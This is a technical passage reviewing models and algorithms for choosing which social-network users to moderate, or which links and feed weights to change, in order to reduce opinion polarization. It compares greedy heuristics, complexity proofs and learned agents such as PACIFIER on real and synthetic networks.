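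In the example, neutralizing both users would bring the index to zero, but an intervener who ran out of money halfway would leave it higher than at the start. The order of the interventions matters, as well as the final list of users.

How much this matters in a large network depends on the average opinion, because the polarization index equals the variance plus the square of that average. Gionis, Terzi and Tsaparas (2013) proved in *Opinion maximization in social networks* that when influence runs equally in both directions and everyone gives their own opinion the same weight, the average expressed opinion equals the average internal opinion, whatever the pattern of links. Neutralizing $k$ committed users from the same side of an evenly divided network of $n$ people therefore moves the average by $k/n$. For one user out of two, the square of that shift is 1/4, which is enough to reverse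 the conclusion. For ten users out of 1,000, it is 0.0001. The two measures would seldom disagree about a balanced campaign on a large network, but they could disagree about a one-sided campaign in a small group.

### Why finding the best set is hard

Researchers prove that a problem is NP-hard by showing that a fast method for solving it would also solve a problem already known to be hard. For ModerateInternal, Matakos and colleagues use subset sum, the problem of choosing a given number of values from a list so that they add up to a target.

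Take the list 2, 3, 7 and look for two numbers that add up to 9. The proof turns each number into a user who holds +1 and links all of them to a central user who holds −1. Each number also serves as a weight, both for that user's link to the centre and for the user's own opinion, so outer users express the midpoint between their internal opinion and whatever the centre expresses. The agent has to neutralize one outer user. If the centre then expresses $z_0$, the sum of squares is

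$$\frac{7}{4}z_0^2 + z_0 + \frac{1}{2}$$

which is lowest at $z_0 = -2/7$. The proof sets the weight of the centre's own opinion, here 8.7, so that $z_0$ reaches this value exactly when the numbers of the users left alone add up to 9. Neutralizing the user with the number 3 gives a sum of squares of 0.357, the lowest possible. Neutralizing the users with 2 or 7 gives 0.359 or 0.390. The best choice thus reveals the answer to the puzzle, 2 + 7. Anyone can check three numbers by hand, but no known method is fast for every long list of very large numbers.

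The proof for ModerateExpressed adapts one by Gionis and colleagues based on vertex cover, the problem of finding a small set of nodes that touches every link. Suppose four users form a ring, all hold +1, and the agent may hold two of them at zero. If it picks opposite corners, the chosen users touch every link, so each remaining user has only neutral neighbours and expresses 1/3, for an index of 0.056. If it picks two adjacent users, the other two are still linked and influence each other, so each expresses 1/2, for an index of 0.125. In networks where everyone has the same number of links, the index reaches its lowest possible value only when the chosen users touch every link. An agent that always found the best set could therefore also tell whether a vertex cover of that size exists.

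These proofs cover worst cases that look little like a polarized platform. The first relies on subset sum, which is hard only when the numbers are very large, so it doesn't establish that ModerateInternal is hard on the unit-weight networks that Matakos and colleagues tested. The second uses a network in which everyone agrees. The best set could be much easier to find in an ordinary network with two camps.

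Greedy methods also lack a performance guarantee. Gionis and colleagues studied a related problem in which a campaign fixes $k$ users' expressed opinions at the positive extreme to make the network as favourable as possible. Each extra user helps, but by less as the campaign grows. This property, called submodularity, guarantees that the greedy method achieves at least 63% of the best possible result. The guarantee doesn't carry over to the polarization index because, as the two-user example shows, making an extra user neutral can raise the index. Mylonas and Spyropoulos leave a formal proof for the greedy method to future work.

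Choosing which users to target is also hard when the intervention changes their stubbornness instead of their opinions. Ristache, Spaeh and Tsourakakis (2024), in *Wiser than the Wisest of Crowds*, let an intervener make $k$ users either completely stubborn or completely open to influence. They measured polarization around the mean and proved that both minimizing and maximizing it are NP-hard and that the objective is not submodular. On a Twitter network discussing the war in Ukraine, changing 50 users this way could cut the gap between what people expressed and the average private opinion by about half or roughly triple it, so either a benevolent planner or an adversary could use the method.

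### Hand-designed selection methods

The methods for ModerateInternal use the fact that the vector of expressed opinions, $z$, is a sum of contributions from each user. A user's contribution is their column of the matrix $Q = (I+L)^{-1}$ multiplied by their internal opinion. Neutralizing that internal opinion subtracts the user's contribution from $z$, so the task is to find the $k$ users whose contributions leave as little as possible when subtracted from $z$.

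GreedyInt, the greedy method, tries subtracting each remaining column, keeps the user who leaves the smallest sum of squares, and repeats. BOMP, short for Binary Orthogonal Matching Pursuit, comes from signal processing. It compares each column $c$ with the current remainder $r$ and picks the largest dot product $r \cdot c$, the sum of their entries multiplied pair by pair. Then it subtracts that column and starts again. The two methods are closely related because

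$$\|r - c\|^2 = \|r\|^2 - 2\,r \cdot c + \|c\|^2$$

GreedyInt uses the whole expression, while BOMP omits the last term, the size of the column. In the twelve-user network, a follower's dot product is 0.65 and a hub's is 0.49, so BOMP picks a follower, as GreedyInt does. Both methods need on the order of $kn^2$ operations, where $n$ is the number of users.

Holding an expressed opinion at zero is harder to simulate, because the chosen user stops responding to neighbours and the matrix itself changes. Inverting it from scratch for every candidate would be hopelessly slow. But only one row changes at a time, and the Sherman-Morrison formula, a standard result in linear algebra, adjusts an existing inverse for such a change. For a trial that holds user $i$ at zero, the calculation reduces to

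$$z_j^{\text{new}} = z_j - \frac{Q_{ji}}{Q_{ii}}\, z_i$$

In the twelve-user network, the ratio between the positive hub and the negative hub is 2/9. Holding the positive hub at zero therefore moves the negative hub from −7/11 to −7/11 − (2/9)(7/11) = −7/9, the value found earlier from the full equations.

GreedyExt, the greedy method for ModerateExpressed, uses this shortcut to test each candidate in a number of operations proportional to $n$. After each pick, it updates the whole matrix $Q$ once for the chosen user, using on the order of $n^2$ operations. The total is about $kn^2$ operations, compared with $kn^3$ if every trial multiplies the full matrix. In timing tests by Matakos and colleagues, the shortcut was about ten times as fast as repeating the averaging rule until opinions settled. Memory is still a limit, since $Q$ has an entry for every pair of users. At eight bytes an entry,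 a network of a million users would need eight terabytes.

Matakos and colleagues also tried three rules of thumb that avoid testing every candidate. ExtremeExpressed picks the user with the strongest expressed opinion, recalculates the network and repeats. ExtremeNeighbours adds up the expressed opinions of each user's neighbours and picks the user with the largest total in either direction. PageRank, Google's measure for ranking web pages, scores users by how central they are in the network and ignores their opinions. In the twelve-user network, ExtremeExpressed first picks a follower, whose expressed opinion is 0.82 compared with 0.64 for a hub, while ExtremeNeighbours and PageRank both pick a hub. The follower is the right first choice for ModerateInternal and the hub is the right one for ModerateExpressed, so each rule starts correctly on only one of the two problems.

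### What the methods chose on real networks

Matakos and colleagues found much the same division between methods on their real networks. For ModerateInternal, GreedyInt gave the lowest polarization index on every network, and BOMP and ExtremeExpressed consistently matched it. PageRank and ExtremeNeighbours did much worse and hardly reduced polarization on the larger networks. On the karate club, the only network small enough to search exhaustively, GreedyInt found the best possible set for every budget up to half of the 34 members. BOMP came very close for budgets of up to six members and also found the best set for larger ones.

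GreedyInt's first picks in the karate club and the network of political books were on the outskirts. Matakos and colleagues conclude that the best strategy for internal opinions is to change people one at a time, because moderation hardly spreads from them to others. A few well-placed conversations are therefore unlikely to calm a whole network. Going to the most extreme person next also works nearly as well as testing everyone, which undermines the case for a sophisticated agent on this problem. Later tests by Liao and colleagues on synthetic networks support this. They scored each method by the polarization left after each pick, as a share of the starting level, averaged over the sequence. ExtremeExpressed scored 0.262 and exhaustive greedy selection 0.261.

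For ModerateExpressed, the same budget reduced polarization much more, and central users mattered more. PageRank and ExtremeNeighbours came close to GreedyExt on four of the five networks, especially with small budgets, while ExtremeExpressed did worst. The advantage of choosing central users shrank as the budget grew. Once the influential users were neutral, GreedyExt gained more from moderating extreme users whom those influential users hadn't reached.

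The network of Clinton and Trump followers was the exception. There, ExtremeExpressed was almost as good as GreedyExt, and the rules that favour central users did poorly except with very small budgets. Its index also barely exceeded the level for randomly assigned opinions. Because supporters of both candidates were already mixed together, a neutral central user had few one-sided neighbourhoods to moderate. The best rule of thumb therefore depends on how polarized the network is, which an operator would have to measure first.

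Matakos and colleagues examined GreedyExt's first ten picks on that network. Nine were well connected, ranking between 2nd and 601st by number of links among 18,267 users, and already expressed opinions within 0.07 of neutral on a scale one unit long. The second pick followed both candidates and so counted as neutral in private too. Only the fourth fitted the usual image of someone in need of moderation, with a strong expressed opinion and few links. The ten included five Trump followers and four Clinton followers, close to the proportions in the whole network.

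These choices would be hard to explain to the selected users, most of whom express almost nothing extreme and are on the list because so many others are connected to them. The gain from each user depends on their opinion staying at exactly zero under constant pressure from both sides, which is the model's least realistic assumption. The users were also selected from a network with little polarization to remove, so a more divided network might produce a different list.

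Matakos and colleagues timed each method on a desktop computer as it chose 10% of the users in the same election network, and the running times differed greatly.

| Method | ModerateInternal (seconds) | ModerateExpressed (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 2,930 | 16,326 |
| BOMP | 2,725 | not applicable |
| ExtremeExpressed | 6 | 87 |
| ExtremeNeighbours | 106 | 121 |
| PageRank | 7 | 17 |

For ModerateInternal, ExtremeExpressed nearly matches the greedy algorithm's result and takes six seconds instead of 49 minutes. A learned method could help more with ModerateExpressed, where GreedyExt takes four and a half hours and no single quick rule comes close to its results on every network and budget.

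### Removing bridges and hubs under biased assimilation

The hub in the twelve-user network both leads its own camp and is the only bridge to the other. *Node Removal Effect on Polarization in Social Networks* (Popp, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, distinguishes between these two roles. A boundary spanner lies on many of the shortest paths through the network and connects well-linked areas. A provincial hub has unusually many links within its own community and few outside it.

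Popp uses the biased-assimilation model rather than the Friedkin-Johnsen model. In the biased-assimilation model, contact with like-minded people can make someone more extreme. Dandekar, Goel and Lee (2012) proposed the model in *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization* and showed that when the bias parameter is above 1, someone surrounded by an unchanging mix of opinions eventually moves all the way to one extreme.

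Popp set the bias at 1.05 and gave no separate weight to each user's own current opinion. Each network had about 100 users in two equal communities, whose opinions started close to the midpoint on opposite sides. With these settings, a network is very likely to end up polarized whichever users are removed, so Popp measured how many rounds it took for opinions to stop changing. For each network, he compared removing five boundary spanners or five provincial hubs with the average of 20 random removals of five users. He ran the comparison on 1,000 synthetic networks and on 1,094 samples from VK, a Russian social networking site.

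| Removed users | Synthetic networks (average 34.5 rounds) | VK samples (average 41.4 rounds) |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary spanners | 7.7 rounds faster | 1.6 rounds faster |
| Provincial hubs | 2.7 rounds slower | 4.9 rounds slower |

Removing bridges sped up polarization and removing community leaders delayed it, as Popp had predicted. Removing bridges had a much weaker effect on VK, perhaps because real communities have several routes between them, so the remaining ones can partly compensate for a lost bridge.

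On the VK samples, removing provincial hubs had an average effect of 4.9 rounds, with a standard deviation of 27.7. Removal therefore probably sped up polarization in many individual networks, so an operator deciding about one network could not rely on the average. In the synthetic networks, most of the supposed hubs were probably ordinary users with few contacts on the other side. Only about one user in a hundred in random networks of this kind would have enough links to qualify, and when fewer than five users met the definition, Popp filled the remaining places with the users whose links were most concentrated in one community.

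The delay also depends on bias staying within a narrow range. When Popp raised the bias parameter from 1.05 to 1.15 on the VK samples, removing provincial hubs no longer made a detectable difference, while removing boundary spanners still sped up polarization by 1.1 rounds. Removing hubs caused a longer delay, 8.1 rounds, when people's own opinions had more weight. Removing one hub delayed polarization by 4.1 rounds, nearly as much as removing five, so most of the effect may come from the most prominent user.

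Where the roles overlap, as they do in the twelve-user hub, results from the Friedkin-Johnsen model clearly count against removal. Results from the biased-assimilation model are more ambiguous, because the same person may be leading one camp towards an extreme and carrying moderating views between the two. Choosing whom to remove by number of links alone would miss the difference between these roles. Popp also kept the remaining links fixed, whereas real users can find new contacts after someone leaves. Whether removal helps could depend on whether they look for those contacts in their own camp or the other one.

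## Training an agent to choose users

Mylonas and Spyropoulos's agent, GNN-GreedyExt, only learns to estimate the results of GreedyExt's trial calculations. PACIFIER is also trained to learn which picks make later ones more effective.

### Imitating the greedy method

Few real networks come with both two clear camps and known opinions, so Mylonas and Spyropoulos trained on artificial ones. They generated 128 networks of 1,000 users each, using a model that creates two communities and gives a few users far more links than the rest. Everyone in one community holds +1 and everyone in the other holds −1. For every user $v$, they calculated how much the polarization index falls when that user's expressed opinion is held at zero:

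$$\text{Gain}(v) = \pi(z_{\text{old}}) - \pi(z_{\text{new}})$$

The training set contained 128,000 solved examples. The neural network is small. It receives two numbers for each user, the internal opinion and the settled expressed opinion. Its two layers pass information between users up to two links apart and represent each user with 16 numbers, which a final step turns into a predicted gain. Larger designs did not perform noticeably better, probably because the area within two links of a user is enough to tell whether that part of the social network is highly polarized.

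The agent scores every user at once, picks the one with the highest score, fixes that user's opinion at zero, recalculates everyone's opinions and repeats. It solves the opinion model once per pick instead of once per candidate. However, it was trained only on networks with no moderated users, and by the fiftieth pick it is scoring a network that already has 49.

The mismatch did little visible harm in tests on three real networks: 105 political books, 2,766 members of two communities on the blogging site LiveJournal, and 5,000 Twitter users who discussed the Greek wiretapping scandal of 2022. With budgets of up to 10% of the users, the index stayed close to GreedyExt's result on all three. Random selection and ExtremeExpressed did worse, but ExtremeExpressed was already known to be weak on this problem. The comparison leaves out PageRank and ExtremeNeighbours, which had come much closer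 to GreedyExt.

GNN-GreedyExt took 31 seconds to pick 50 users on LiveJournal, compared with 297 for GreedyExt. On the Twitter network, it took 154 seconds instead of 2,571, a 16-fold speed-up. These times exclude training time.

The speed-up also depends on how GreedyExt is programmed. Its 2,571 seconds on the Twitter network is about 10 milliseconds per trial, roughly the time a computer takes to multiply a 5,000-by-5,000 matrix by a vector. The Sherman-Morrison shortcut needs a tiny fraction of that arithmetic. Matakos and colleagues' own program took 16,326 seconds to choose 10% of 18,267 users. If its running time grows with $kn^2$, it would choose 50 users out of 5,000 in about 34 seconds, well under the learned agent's 154. The estimate is rough, and the computers differed, but it suggests that much of the measured advantage comes from a slow version of the greedy method. The case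 for the learned agent is stronger on opinion models that have no such shortcut, as Mylonas and Spyropoulos point out.

### The inputs to PACIFIER

PACIFIER trains on much smaller networks, with at most 50 users. In *Pacing Opinion Polarization via Graph Reinforcement Learning*, the preprint version of the PACIFIER paper, Liao (2026) builds each network from two camps of equal size. Within a camp, the Barabási-Albert model adds users one at a time and tends to link each newcomer to users who already have many links, which produces a few hubs. Liao then adds random links between the camps, many in some networks and hardly any in others. One camp holds opinion +1 and the other −1. Liao discards networks that start with an index below 0.4, because they have too little polarization for the agent to learn much from the rewards.

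The agent receives four numbers for each user $v$ at step $t$:

$$x_t(v) = [\,s_t(v),\ s_0(v),\ \text{mark}_t(v),\ c(v)\,]$$

They are the user's current opinion, the user's initial opinion, a flag that is 1 if the agent has already chosen the user and 0 otherwise, and the cost of moderating the user.

The mark is necessary because moderation leaves every link in place, so the graph doesn't show which users the agent has already chosen. When an agent removes users instead, their absence from the graph records those choices. In the ring of four users who all hold +1, once the agent has held one user at zero, the best second pick is the user opposite. But a graph neural network that receives only the links and internal opinions gives all three remaining users the same score, because every user in the ring has an internal opinion of +1 and two neighbours with the same opinion. A random tie-break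 therefore produces the worse choice two times out of three.

Liao calls this problem state aliasing because different histories produce states that look the same. When the mark is included, the first layer passes it to the chosen user's two neighbours but not to the opposite corner, so the network can learn to score the neighbours and the opposite corner differently. A current opinion of zero would give some of the same information, but not for a user who was neutral to begin with. GNN-GreedyExt doesn't need a mark because it recalculates opinions after each pick, and the milder opinions around a moderated user show where it has already acted.

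PACIFIER also receives six numbers about the network as a whole. Two are the share of users already chosen and the share of links that touch them. One is the share of all links that still join unmoderated users from opposite camps. The other three count two-link paths through unmoderated users, in the whole network and within each camp. A user with ten links is in the middle of 45 such paths, while a user with two links is in the middle of one, so these counts stay high until the agent has chosen the users with the most links.

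The encoder, the part of the agent that describes the network, is a graph neural network. In each layer, it adds up the lists of numbers that describe a user's neighbours. An extra node that represents no real user adds up everyone's lists to summarize the whole network. To score a user, the decoder multiplies every number in the user's list by every number in the summary and condenses the products with learned weights. It then feeds the result, along with the six network-wide numbers, into a small neural network that outputs the score. The multiplication lets a user's score depend on the state of the whole network. For example, a hub that bridges the camps could score higher when few other links connect them.

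### Rewards and the order of picks

Liao judges a sequence of picks by its accumulated normalized polarization, or ANP. This is the polarization left at each stage as a share of the starting level, averaged over the whole sequence:

$$\text{ANP} = \frac{1}{k+1}\sum_{t=0}^{k}\frac{\pi(z^{(t)})}{\pi(z^{(0)})}$$

Here $z^{(t)}$ is the set of expressed opinions after $t$ picks, once opinions have settled. Suppose that, in the twelve-user network with two hubs, an agent holds both hubs and one of the positive hub's followers at zero.

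| Order | Start | After 1 pick | After 2 picks | After 3 picks | ANP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive hub, negative hub, follower | 0.625 | 0.484 | 0.208 | 0.188 | 0.60 |
| Follower, positive hub, negative hub | 0.625 | 0.527 | 0.463 | 0.188 | 0.72 |

Both orders moderate the same people and end at the same level of polarization, but starting with the hubs removes most of it sooner. This helps if a campaign takes months or might lose its funding halfway. If all three interventions happen on the same day, the order makes no practical difference.

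The preprint's formula divides by the number of users instead of the starting index. Applied as written, it would put every score on a network of 2,000 users below 0.0005, but the reported scores are more than a hundred times larger. The choice of divisor affects comparisons between networks, but not comparisons between methods on the same network.

When all users cost the same, the reward after each pick is minus the remaining polarization, scaled by a constant, so a sequence with a lower ANP earns a higher total reward. If the reward were instead the drop in polarization at each pick, the total would be the difference between the starting and final levels, which is 0.438 for both rows of the table. Unless later rewards were discounted, both orders would earn the same total, and training would not favor the better one.

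When users have different costs, PACIFIER multiplies the polarization remaining after each choice by the chosen user's share of the total cost, then adds the results to get a penalty. Suppose two users cost 1 and 3, and polarization falls to 50 after either is chosen and to 20 after both. Choosing the lower-cost user first gives a penalty of 0.25 × 50 + 0.75 × 20 = 27.5, while the reverse order gives 0.75 × 50 + 0.25 × 20 = 42.5. The agent therefore learns to make low-cost improvements early, while polarization is still high.

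The decoder's score, called a Q-value, estimates the total reward from picking a user now and choosing well afterwards. During training the agent picks mostly at random at first, then increasingly follows its own scores. It stores short stretches of experience and learns from random samples of them. PACIFIER uses multi-step Q-learning, so the target for each score combines the next $m$ rewards with an estimate of everything after them:

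$$y_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{m-1} r_{t+m-1} + \gamma^m \max_v Q(s_{t+m}, v)$$

In this formula $s_{t+m}$ is the state $m$ picks later, and $\gamma$ is a discount that can give later rewards less weight. Suppose $m$ is 5 and polarization after the next five picks is 60, 52, 45, 40 and 36. If the agent values the best continuation at −100, the target without discounting is −333. A prediction of −300 would then be too high, and training would lower it. The estimate of the continuation comes from a copy of the neural network that is updated only occasionally, so that the target doesn't shift at every training step.

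The greedy variant, PACIFIER-Greedy, has the same encoder and decoder but learns to predict only the immediate reward. During training it picks users entirely at random, so unlike GNN-GreedyExt it trains on networks where some users are already moderated, although not the ones it would pick using its own predictions.

### Which parts of the design matter

Liao removed one component at a time from both versions of PACIFIER, retrained them, and tested them on 15 Twitter networks. The table shows the average change in ANP, where positive means worse. Mask1 and mask2 are two parts of the marking that records earlier picks.

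| Version and problem | Without network-wide numbers | Without mask1 | Without mask2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, ModerateInternal | +0.6% | −1.5% | +29.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, ModerateInternal | +5.4% | +3.3% | +4.4% |
| Greedy, ModerateExpressed | +0.9% | +8.2% | +36.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, ModerateExpressed | +13.9% | +21.8% | +28.7% |

A record of past picks is clearly important for ModerateExpressed. For ModerateInternal, the greedy variant without mask2 averaged 0.371, far worse than random selection's 0.295. But the complete greedy variant averaged 0.297, which is no better than random selection. These results show which parts an agent depends on, but not that it performs the task well.

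The network-wide numbers helped the reinforcement-learning version much more than the greedy one, plausibly because an agent needs to know how much polarization remains to estimate long-term reward. Their benefit varied widely between networks. Removing them from the reinforcement-learning version for ModerateExpressed raised ANP by 54% on one network and lowered it by 3% on another. For ModerateInternal, the greedy version did better without them on ten of the 15 networks. Average differences of 1% or 2% may only reflect variation between training runs.

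### Planning without feedback

PACIFIER normally follows a no-feedback rule, which the preprint calls one-shot planning. The agent receives the links, the internal opinions and the settled expressed opinions once, at the start, and must produce the complete ordered list of users. As it plans, it updates the marks and the chosen users' own opinions, but it gets no information about how anyone else responds. GreedyExt and GNN-GreedyExt break this rule because they recalculate everyone's opinions after each pick.

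This saves a lot of time. In tests on artificial networks averaging 450 users, methods that recalculated opinions after each pick took four to seven times as long as PACIFIER, and an exhaustive greedy search took about 600 times as long. On a Twitter network of 155,599 users, PACIFIER took about 89 seconds, while the quick rules of thumb took 13 seconds or less.

Recalculating opinions improved ANP only slightly, and Liao concludes that the learned policy already captures most of the achievable benefit. But the feedback in this experiment came from the same model the agent had trained on. The Friedkin-Johnsen model has no randomness, so the recalculated opinions followed entirely from information the agent had at the start. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an operator can do without observing real people.

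The first person on the list might refuse, or might agree and then lose their followers. Without real feedback, the agent would carry on as if the intervention had worked. It might even avoid that person's neighbours, because the mark implies that the neighbours' opinions have already softened.

Liao's other argument for planning once is that links on a real platform may change before opinions settle, so recalculated opinions could describe a network that no longer exists. This problem makes the recalculations less reliable, but it weakens a plan made entirely in advance even more. An operator could instead carry out the first ten interventions, measure opinions again and plan the rest from the new data. The agent can start from any graph and set of opinions, so its design wouldn't need to change. Measuring opinions would be harder, since estimates based on follows or retweets may take months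 to reflect a change.

### FINDER and small training graphs

PACIFIER takes its training approach largely from FINDER, a reinforcement-learning system introduced in 2020 that chooses which nodes to remove to break up a network as quickly as possible. *Garbage in Garbage out* (2025), which applies FINDER to criminal networks, describes FINDER's training on artificial graphs of 30 to 50 nodes. FINDER minimizes accumulated normalized connectivity, the average share of the original connectivity that remains after each removal. ANP applies the same idea to polarization.

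The environment has to solve the opinion model after every practice pick. This takes almost no time for 50 users, so training on small graphs is practical. FINDER showed that policies trained on small graphs could work on much larger real networks, but it dealt with connectivity, which depends only on links, while polarization also depends on where opinions lie and how far influence travels.

Some of PACIFIER's inputs also change with the size of the network. One is the share of users already chosen. The first pick raises it to 2% in a network of 50 users, but a thousand picks raise it to only 0.6% in the network of 155,599. With any realistic budget on a large platform, this share stays below the lowest non-zero value from training.

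The real test networks also tend to have fewer links per user. According to the preprint's figures, artificial networks of 30 to 50 users average at least 3.56 links per user, while 13 of the 15 real networks average fewer than that and nine average fewer than three. Liao nevertheless says the statistics of the real networks fall within the range of the artificial ones. A connected network with around two links per user is close to a tree, with a single route between most pairs of users, and an agent trained on denser networks has had little practice with that structure.

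FINDER selects nodes in batches to save time. *Garbage in Garbage out* notes that the nodes within a batch have no order, which may make FINDER less effective when an operator removes nodes one by one. Batching could also undermine PACIFIER's marking, since users picked together would be scored without regard to one another. Liao's estimate of near-linear running time covers one round of scoring and sorting, so the time for a long sequence would stay near-linear only if the agent picked many users in each round.

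An agent may need retraining when the costs of removing nodes change. *Deep-learning-aided dismantling of interdependent networks* (2026) used the existing FINDER model where all removals cost the same, but retrained it for other cost settings. The survey *Critical Nodes Identification in Complex Networks* (2025) describes seven other reinforcement-learning systems for choosing nodes, several built for particular problems such as spreading influence or finding fragile nodes.

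### Learned methods against simple ones

Learned methods have a poor record on better-studied problems of this kind. *A Benchmark Study of Deep-RL Methods for Maximum Coverage Problems over Graphs* (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested five of these methods on up to 20 real networks. One task was to choose *k* nodes that, together with their neighbours, cover as much of the network as possible. The other was influence maximization, which means choosing *k* people to start a message that then spreads at random along links.

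On coverage, Lazy Greedy was at least as good as every learned method and used less time and memory. It gives the same kind of result as ordinary greedy selection but skips most of the calculations. A node's gain can only shrink as the selected set grows, so the method rechecks only the candidates that looked best in the previous round. The best learned method, GCOMB, often came close in quality but took more than ten times as long with small budgets and up to a hundred times as long with large ones. The slowest learned method to train needed 432 minutes. In that time, Lazy Greedy could have solved between 5,750 and 29,522 problems of 200 picks each, depending on the network.

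On influence maximization, established algorithms with performance guarantees beat the learned methods in most scenarios and usually ran 10 to 10,000 times as fast, even excluding the learned methods' training time. The exceptions were mainly networks where choosing more people hardly increased the spread, so many choices were about equally good. Liang and colleagues also found that earlier studies of learned methods for coverage had left out the Lazy Greedy algorithm, and that this omission made the learned methods look better than they were.

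Liang and colleagues also asked whether an operator could tell in advance that a trained model suits a new network. Researchers often promise that learned methods will work well on graphs from the "same distribution" as the training graphs, but don't define this rigorously. Liang's team tried several detailed measures of similarity on two networks. Calculating these measures took about 2 to 1,850 times as long as solving the original problem with an established algorithm.

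These results don't carry over directly to polarization. Coverage and influence are both submodular, so greedy selection has a performance guarantee and Lazy Greedy's shortcut doesn't change which users are selected. Neither holds for the polarization index, which leaves more room for a learned agent to do better. A fair test would still count training time and compare the agent with a fast version of GreedyExt and with the rules that favour central users. GNN-GreedyExt's published tests don't meet that standard.

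### Choices for a builder

Before training an agent, a builder should check that the task is hard enough to need one. Mylonas and Spyropoulos include random selection for this reason. If random selection does nearly as well as GreedyExt, either the users are roughly interchangeable or the budget is so large that the choice of users hardly matters.

The training networks should match the target network's density and its share of links between camps. An agent that does well on new artificial networks but worse than PageRank on the real one has probably trained on the wrong kind of graph. If it also does poorly on artificial networks like those it trained on, the problem is more likely its inputs or reward.

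A poor reward is harder to spot because the agent may maximize it very well. Early reductions improve ANP more than later ones, so an agent could achieve a good average and still finish with more polarization than another method. Plotting the index after every pick would show this. If the operator cares only about the final level, the reward should depend on that level alone.

The planning horizon, the number of picks over which the agent tries to maximize reward, should match the actual budget. In the earlier example, Bob is the better first pick only if there will be a second, so an agent trained for two picks would choose wrongly if it had only one. Comparing the reinforcement-learning and greedy versions shows whether looking ahead improves results. If they score the same, the builder can use the greedy one, which is simpler to train.

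The builder has to decide how many interventions to carry out before measuring opinions again. The model predicts how much the chosen users' neighbours should moderate their views, and measuring after the first batch tests that prediction. If the neighbours' views haven't changed, the prediction was wrong for that network, and the remaining picks depend on the same model. Retraining the agent in the same simulation won't help.

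## Changing links and feeds

A platform can change what people see without persuading anyone, because its ranking algorithm already determines how often each account's posts appear. Rácz and Rigobon note in *Towards Consensus* that Facebook or Twitter can't dictate whom people befriend or follow, but can raise or lower the share of the feed that each contact gets. The platform can also undo such a change quickly, and it doesn't have to pay or ban anybody.

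Changing a link's weight can reduce polarization as much as moderating a prominent user. In the twelve-user network with two hubs, doubling the weight of the link between the hubs lowers the polarization index from 0.625 to 0.484, the same reduction as holding one hub's expressed opinion at zero.

### Choosing links under the Friedkin-Johnsen model

Musco and colleagues asked what the ideal network would look like if a platform could redraw every link, keeping only the total link weight fixed. They minimize the sum of polarization $P$, the squared distances from the average opinion, and disagreement $D$ between neighbours. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, this sum has a simple form:

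$$P + D = \bar{s}^{\top}(I+L)^{-1}\bar{s}$$

Here $\bar{s}$ is the list of internal opinions with their average subtracted. The sum is a convex function of the link weights, so a search can't get stuck at a low point that isn't the lowest, and standard methods find the best network in polynomial time. The convexity depends on giving the two terms equal weight, and disagreement alone, for example, is not convex.

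The ideal network doesn't need many links. On a Twitter network of 548 users and 3,638 links, the optimal version spread its weight over 120,000 links, but a thinned version with 3,455 links scored almost exactly the same. The best networks looked close to random, with no division into two blocks.

The sizes of the reported improvements are less trustworthy. Musco and colleagues report that the sum fell more than 60,000-fold, from 138.02 to 0.0022, on a Reddit network with a total weight of 8,969. This is impossible under their own formula, because the eigenvalues of $I+L$ lie between 1 and 1 + 2 × 8,969, so rearranging the links can reduce the sum by a factor of at most 17,939. The starting value on Twitter, 199.84, is also too high, since 548 users with opinions between 0 and 1 could produce at most 137. Perhaps the real opinions were on a different scale.

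No platform could replace its whole network. In 2021, Zhu and colleagues proposed a more realistic version, in which the platform adds *k* new links to an existing network to lower the same sum. Their greedy method adds the link that lowers the sum most, recalculates and repeats. According to *Rebalancing Social Feed to Minimize Polarization and Disagreement* (Cinus, Gionis and Bonchi, 2023), this method comes within a constant factor of the best result even though the objective isn't submodular, but its running time grows with the cube of the number of users. There are also many links to consider, about 50 million in a network of 10,000 users. *Fast Computation and Optimization for Opinion-Based Quantities of Friedkin-Johnsen Model* (2026) limits the search to a list of candidate links and offers a faster algorithm.

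The Sherman-Morrison formula shows which links this method favours. Adding a link of weight 1 between users $i$ and $j$ lowers the sum by

$$\frac{(z_i - z_j)^2}{1 + Q_{ii} + Q_{jj} - 2Q_{ij}}$$

where $Q = (I+L)^{-1}$ as before. The numerator is largest for people who express very different opinions. In the twelve-user network, linking two followers from opposite camps, who express 9/11 and −9/11, lowers the sum from 9.45 to 8.17. Polarization falls from 7.50 to 5.84, while disagreement rises from 1.95 to 2.33 because the new link joins two people who disagree.

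The expression is never negative, so by this measure no new link can do harm. Rácz and Rigobon argue that the sum of polarization and disagreement is a poor guide to polarization, partly because disagreement grows with the number of links and dominates the sum in dense networks. They minimize polarization alone, allowing the platform to change the weights of at most *k* pairs of users, and prove that some new links increase polarization.

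Suppose Eva privately holds +1 and has two friends at −0.8, while Tom holds −1 and has two friends at +0.8. Eva expresses +0.10 and her friends express −0.35, and Tom's side is the mirror image. If the platform links Eva and Tom, they pull each other to +0.05 and −0.05. Eva then moderates her friends less, so they move further from neutral, to −0.375, and the same happens on Tom's side. The polarization index rises from 0.085 to 0.095, but the sum of polarization and disagreement falls from 1.32 to 1.30, so the link would be an improvement under the method of Zhu and colleagues.

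Rácz and Rigobon suggest two greedy rules that target polarization alone. One adds the link that immediately reduces polarization the most, and the other links the two people who disagree most. Across six real and artificial networks, they found that a few well-chosen links could reduce polarization considerably where the network began with strong communities. Two of the strategies they tested also moved people with extreme opinions closer to the centre of the network, which a platform might not want.

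### Rebalancing existing feeds

Cinus and colleagues change how much of a user's feed each followed account gets, without adding links or changing the user's total. Links run one way, from follower to followed, and the objective is again the sum of polarization and disagreement. In the twelve-user network, suppose we double the opposing hub's weight in each hub's feed and cut each follower's weight by 20%. The hubs then express opinions of 3/7 and −3/7, and the polarization index falls from 0.625 to 0.456.

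With one-way links, the objective is no longer convex, so the method isn't guaranteed to find the best answer. It repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the objective fastest, then sets negative weights to zero and rescales the weights in each user's feed to their original total. Each round takes time roughly proportional to the number of links. On a Flickr network of two million users and 31 million links, a full run took 56 to 79 minutes.

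The method beat three simple rules in tests. On a network of 7,281 Twitter users who discussed Brexit, it scored 0.28 on Cinus and colleagues' measure of improvement. Favouring accounts with opposing views scored 0.20, favouring neutral accounts 0.19, and favouring popular accounts −0.02, slightly worse than doing nothing. The two better rules achieved about 70% of the method's gain in a fraction of a second, which may be good enough for many platforms.

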